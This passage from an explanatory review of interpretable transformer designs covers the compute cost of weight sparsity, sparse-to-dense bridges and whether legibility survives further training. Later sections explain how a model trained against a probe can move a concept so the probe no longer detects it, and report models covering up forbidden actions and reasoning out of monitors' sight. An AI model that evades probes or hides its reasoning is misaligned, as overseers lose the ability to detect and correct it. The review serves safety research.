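How much of a model's behaviour depends on multidimensional concepts varies with the mix of tasks. The weekday circle, for example, might be responsible for every answer about weekdays and irrelevant to everything else. In patching experiments on GPT-J, the number helix recovered 86% of the real activation's effect on addition, but only 66% on multiplication by 1.5. These figures can't be separated cleanly into linear and nonlinear parts, because the helix includes a line.

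Published examples can't settle the matter either. Lee and colleagues' table of evidence has twelve entries for linear representations and five for other shapes, but researchers mostly picked those concepts by hand. Engels and colleagues searched without choosing concepts first, and found fewer circles and similar shapes than they expected. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether they have too many dimensions to recognise, or whether the method of grouping SAE directions missed them.

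## What does legibility cost, and could a frontier model be trained for it?

Most designs that make a transformer easier to read also make it more expensive than an ordinary model of equal ability. Weight sparsity adds the most expense. Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as comparable dense models, both in training and in use. At that ratio, matching a dense model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to train a readable frontier model with their method, or to interpret an existing one completely.

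### Why zeros save so little

A model with one nonzero weight in 1,000 needs only a thousandth of the multiplications that a dense model does, but graphics chips are poorly suited to skipping the rest. They get most of their speed from tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the tensor cores can do about 989 trillion operations per second and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. A block of 128 by 256 weights has 32,768 entries, of which about 33 would be nonzero at this sparsity. If the nonzero weights are scattered at random, almost every block contains some, so the tensor cores can skip almost none of the blocks and nearly all their multiplications are by zero.

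A program can instead pick out the nonzero weights and process them on the slower cores, which run at about a sixteenth of the speed of the faster ones. Even in theory, this helps only when fewer than about 6% of weights are nonzero. Fetching scattered numbers from memory takes extra time, and Gao and colleagues found the slower cores more efficient when fewer than 1% of weights were nonzero. They argue that a purpose-built chip would not close the gap either, because the wiring needed to bring any weight to any arithmetic unit would take up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic.

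Training adds a further problem, because each layer needs three large matrix products:

1. The weights times the activations give the layer's output.
2. The weights times the output's gradients give the gradients for the previous layer.
3. The activations times the output's gradients give the gradients for the weights.

The first two products involve the sparse weight matrix, but the third multiplies two dense matrices and produces a gradient for every weight, including the zeros. The training method needs those gradients because a removed weight returns only if its update is large enough. All three products are about the same size, so even if the first two took no time, the last one would still take a third of the original time, and training would be at most three times faster.

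The optimiser also keeps two running averages for every weight, including the zeros. When Gao and colleagues kept these averages only for the most important weights, the model learned noticeably worse. They also introduce the zeros gradually, over the first half of training (the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models), so there are fewer zeros to exploit for much of the run.

The estimate of 100 to 1,000 reflects current methods, and better ones could lower it. The researchers wrote faster routines but mostly did not train with them, because that would have required rebuilding their code and slowed their experiments. They also suggest updating the choice of nonzero weights less often and reviving the many neurons that die.

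Another option is to arrange the zeros in a pattern that chips can exploit. Tensor cores have a faster mode for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This mode can at most double the speed, and Gao and colleagues usually gained less. Larger blocks of zeros would save more, but they would prevent a neuron from connecting to whichever few channels suit it.

Mixtures of experts use the largest blocks, since a whole expert either runs or doesn't. Gao and colleagues hope to combine them with weight sparsity. They suggest that a model that uses only some of its weights on each token could have more nonzero weights in total without mixing its computations. But Mack and colleagues point out that a chip must load an expert's weights from memory before using them. If 1,000 tokens in a batch need the same expert, the chip can load it once for all of them, but it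 may have to load an expert for a rare concept for just one token. The narrow experts that would be easiest to read are therefore the least efficient to run. This is why Mack and colleagues compute their feature directions instead of storing them.

### The penalty for other designs

Other designs have much smaller penalties, though researchers have measured them in different units:

| Design | Cost relative to a dense model with about the same loss |
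|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | 100–1,000 times the computation |
| Parity bottlenecks, 1.3 billion parameters | 8–14 times the training computation |
| Sparse Transformer | 8 times the MLP neurons |
| Codebooks, eight active codes at each attention head | 2.6 times the parameters |
| Backpack | 1.4 times the parameters |
| Bilinear MLPs with polynomial attention | 1.04 times the data |
| SoLU with normalisation | 0.95–1.05 times the parameters |

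With the same training text, computation rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in use, so most of these figures are roughly comparable. The Sparse Transformer's figure is the width of its MLP, eight times the standard, and has to be converted into computation. In a standard layer, the attention matrices take about 4 units of arithmetic per token and the MLP's two matrices take 8, for a total of 12. In the wider MLP, computing which neurons fire takes 32 units. Computing the output takes almost nothing if the program skips the silent neurons, and another 32 units if it doesn't. Including attention, the total is 36 or 68 units, about three to six times the dense model's.

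For the parity models, most of the extra training compute comes from using more text. The larger one was trained on 20 billion tokens, 6.7 times as many as the 3 billion used for its dense counterpart, so each token must have taken only about 1.2 to 2.1 times as much compute. Such a model might therefore not need much more compute to use once trained. But a developer who already trains on most of the suitable text would struggle to find nearly seven times more.

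Some comparisons are missing. Guide Labs has compared Steerling-8B with other companies' models, but those comparisons don't isolate the effect of its concept units. PRISM's average accuracy was up to 2.5 percentage points below that of matched dense models, but we can't tell from this how much more computation would close the gap.

The designs provide different amounts of legibility, so the one with the smallest penalty is not necessarily the best. SoLU had almost no penalty but may not have improved legibility in its largest model, and Riggs had not yet interpreted the bilinear models when he reported their penalty. Most of the figures come from models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, so the penalty at frontier scale is unknown.

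### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

A readable model that is too expensive to replace a dense one might still help explain it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to imitate a finished dense model, and connected the two with bridges before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder and a decoder:

s ≈ AbsTopK(Eh)

h ≈ Ds

Here h is the dense model's residual stream vector, s is the sparse model's, and AbsTopK keeps the entries with the largest absolute values. A bridge resembles an SAE, except that its units are channels the sparse model uses in its own computation.

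The sparse model and the bridges train on several losses at once. One is the sparse model's ordinary prediction loss, and another penalises errors in translation between h and s. The rest come from hybrid passes, in which the dense model processes a text up to some layer, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers, or the reverse. These losses push the hybrid's predictions towards those of the dense model. A four-layer transformer has eight attention and MLP layers, so choosing the sparse or dense version of each would give 256 combinations. The researchers used only those with a single switch between models.

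They then tested whether an edit to one readable channel in the sparse model would have the expected effect on the dense one. The edit adds this vector to the dense model's activation:

strength × (target value − current value) × the channel's decoder vector

The edit strength runs from 0 to 1. If a channel's value is 2 inside a double-quoted string and −2 inside a single-quoted one, an edit at full strength adds −4 times the decoder vector.

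In one test, the researchers gave the dense model a double-quoted string and edited the channel for quote type, and the probability that the model would close the string with a single quote rose steeply. In the other, the model had to put a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True". The researchers edited a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. The edit made a colon more likely after "return True", but the effect was weaker, and they describe it as consistent with a partial edit.

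These results suggest that the two channels correspond to something the dense model uses. They don't show that the dense model calculates it in the same way, because the hybrid passes compare the models only at the boundaries between layers. The researchers also chose both channels by hand, in four-layer models. A useful test would compare the bridge with a simpler method, such as subtracting the dense model's own activations on the two prompts.

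### Smaller models and narrower ones

Bridges alone do not avoid the penalty, because a sparse model that imitates everything a frontier model does would have to be as capable. Gao and colleagues propose two ways to save computation.

One option is to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for patterns in their circuits that might recur in larger models. This depends on sparse and dense models of different sizes learning similar solutions. There is some evidence that they do, since the same tokens are hard for both kinds of model, and the long lists that caused errors in the sparse bracket circuit also caused them in dense models. But two models can make the same mistakes for different reasons. A model at GPT-3's level may also lack the abilities that matter most for safety, such as sustained deception. At current efficiency,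 training such a model would take 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an equivalent dense model.

The other is to train a sparse model with bridges on a single important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. Gao and colleagues think the result could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The training text is hard to choose, because if a model deceives people in situations the text doesn't cover, the sparse copy may miss those dangerous cases and explain only the ones in the text.

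Researchers at Anthropic are studying whether they could recover a sparse model from a dense one without training a new model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) breaks a one-layer transformer down into connections between tokens, positions, features and output scores, and rates each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps. The researchers hope to identify and delete the interference weights. This would avoid the cost of sparse training, but a one-layer model is far smaller than a frontier model.

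### Does legibility last through further training?

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. A model that was readable after pretraining may not stay readable.

Ordinary fine-tuning would preserve some structural limits, but developers would have to enforce others. TopK is part of the computation, so a Sparse Transformer would still have at most eight active neurons per layer. A weight-sparse model would lose its sparsity almost at once, because a single update can make most of the zeros nonzero. Developers would have to keep resetting the smallest weights to zero. Even if the sparsity held, a neuron that detected thunder could come to detect something else, making its old label wrong. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) lists such drift among the hardest unsolved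 problems.

The same essay reports that Goodfire trained a probe to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and used it to reward a model for avoiding them. After billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is encouraging, because so much training could have changed how the model represents hallucinations. But the probe set the rewards by reading a frozen copy of the model, so training did not reward the model for changing its own activations to hide hallucinations. The test also covers only one concept, so it is weak evidence about whether thousands of neuron labels would remain correct. Researchers could test that by labelling random neurons in a sparse model and a loss-matched dense one, fine-tuning both in the same way, and scoring the old labels again.

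### Should training use what interpretability finds?

Goodfire wants to go further and use interpretability to choose what a model learns, which it calls intentional design. In its main example, a model trains on maths solutions written in the style of a pirate. To see what the model would learn, Goodfire calculates for each SAE feature

contribution = average over tokens of a(v·g)

where a is the feature's activation, v is its direction and g is the gradient in the residual stream. Training on this text strengthens features for maths, but also features for pirate speech, encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". A developer could then keep the maths and reject the rest. Goodfire argues that this would let people correct a model in ordinary language, and would catch unintended lessons before they cause harm.

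Many researchers object that optimising against a measure degrades it. Suppose a model marks a false claim with the activation (4, 0), a probe reads the first number, and later layers use the sum of both. If training penalises the probe's reading, the model can switch to (0, 4). The probe now reads 0, but the sum is still 4, so the model behaves as before and developers can no longer use the probe to detect the problem.

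Goodfire accepts that simple methods fail in this way. Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work either, because the model learns the style another way. In the essay, Goodfire says that other algorithms succeed and names gradient routing as one influence, but doesn't specify the algorithms. Its general rule is to avoid working against what the model is being trained to learn.

The hallucination experiment shows one way to do this. The probe read a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by moving a concept to another part of its own activations as in the example above. The model might still learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy doesn't recognise, especially once it has learned facts that the copy hasn't.

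Choosing which parts of the gradient to use has a different weakness. An SAE leaves part of every activation unexplained, so the model could still learn unwanted things through that unlabelled part. Goodfire reports that training has not bypassed its methods so far, but describes them as suited to relatively simple behaviours.

An interpretability tool used to train a model also can no longer serve as an independent check on it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed reserving interpretability as a test set for checking models after training. In discussing this proposal, Goodfire suggests training with tools that need little compute, such as SAEs and transcoders, and testing with tools that need more, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. It concedes that this works less well if all the tools rely on the same assumptions.

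Repeated testing also weakens a reserved tool, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose the tool misses one faulty model in ten, and a developer whose method always produces faulty models keeps retraining until one passes. If the results are independent, the chance that one passes within ten attempts is about 65%.

The objection applies more to some transformers designed to be readable than to others. A limit such as TopK holds whatever the model learns, although one neuron can still carry several meanings. Training a unit to match a concept's labels is riskier, because the unit can match them and still carry other information. Training directly on an automated interpretability score would be riskier still, since even untrained networks can score well.

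### What laboratories are working on

Large laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had replaced ambitious reverse engineering with work on specific safety problems where they could measure progress. One reason was disappointment with earlier work. Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024, when his team was improving SAEs' scores without knowing whether better scores made the SAEs useful.

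A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that such reasoning steers people away from important science, because it is almost impossible to predict how the greatest breakthroughs will be useful. Weight-sparse transformers illustrate the disagreement, since they have little practical use today but have provided circuits that people can follow weight by weight.

Anthropic followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models by decomposing them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey gives several reasons:

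- Models have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.
- Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
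- Developers need to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and to predict how further training will affect a model.

All of these concern existing dense models, so they favour tools that work without retraining. One such tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts present in a middle layer from how small changes to that layer affect later ones. In October 2026, Anthropic described a version that sorts activations into clusters and discards those that give poor readings. It found the concepts involved in a model's reasoning more reliably, but it doesn't show how the model computes with them, as a circuit would.

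Concern about hidden reasoning could still affect how developers design frontier models. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Anthropic assesses the safety and monitorability of major algorithmic advances before using them in training. Such a check could stop a developer from adopting a design that makes models harder to monitor, but it would not by itself require a more legible one. Training a more legible model would be a much larger commitment. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, and Amodei called that substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Even an eightfold rise in training computation, the low end of the estimate for parity models, would probably delay a company much longer.
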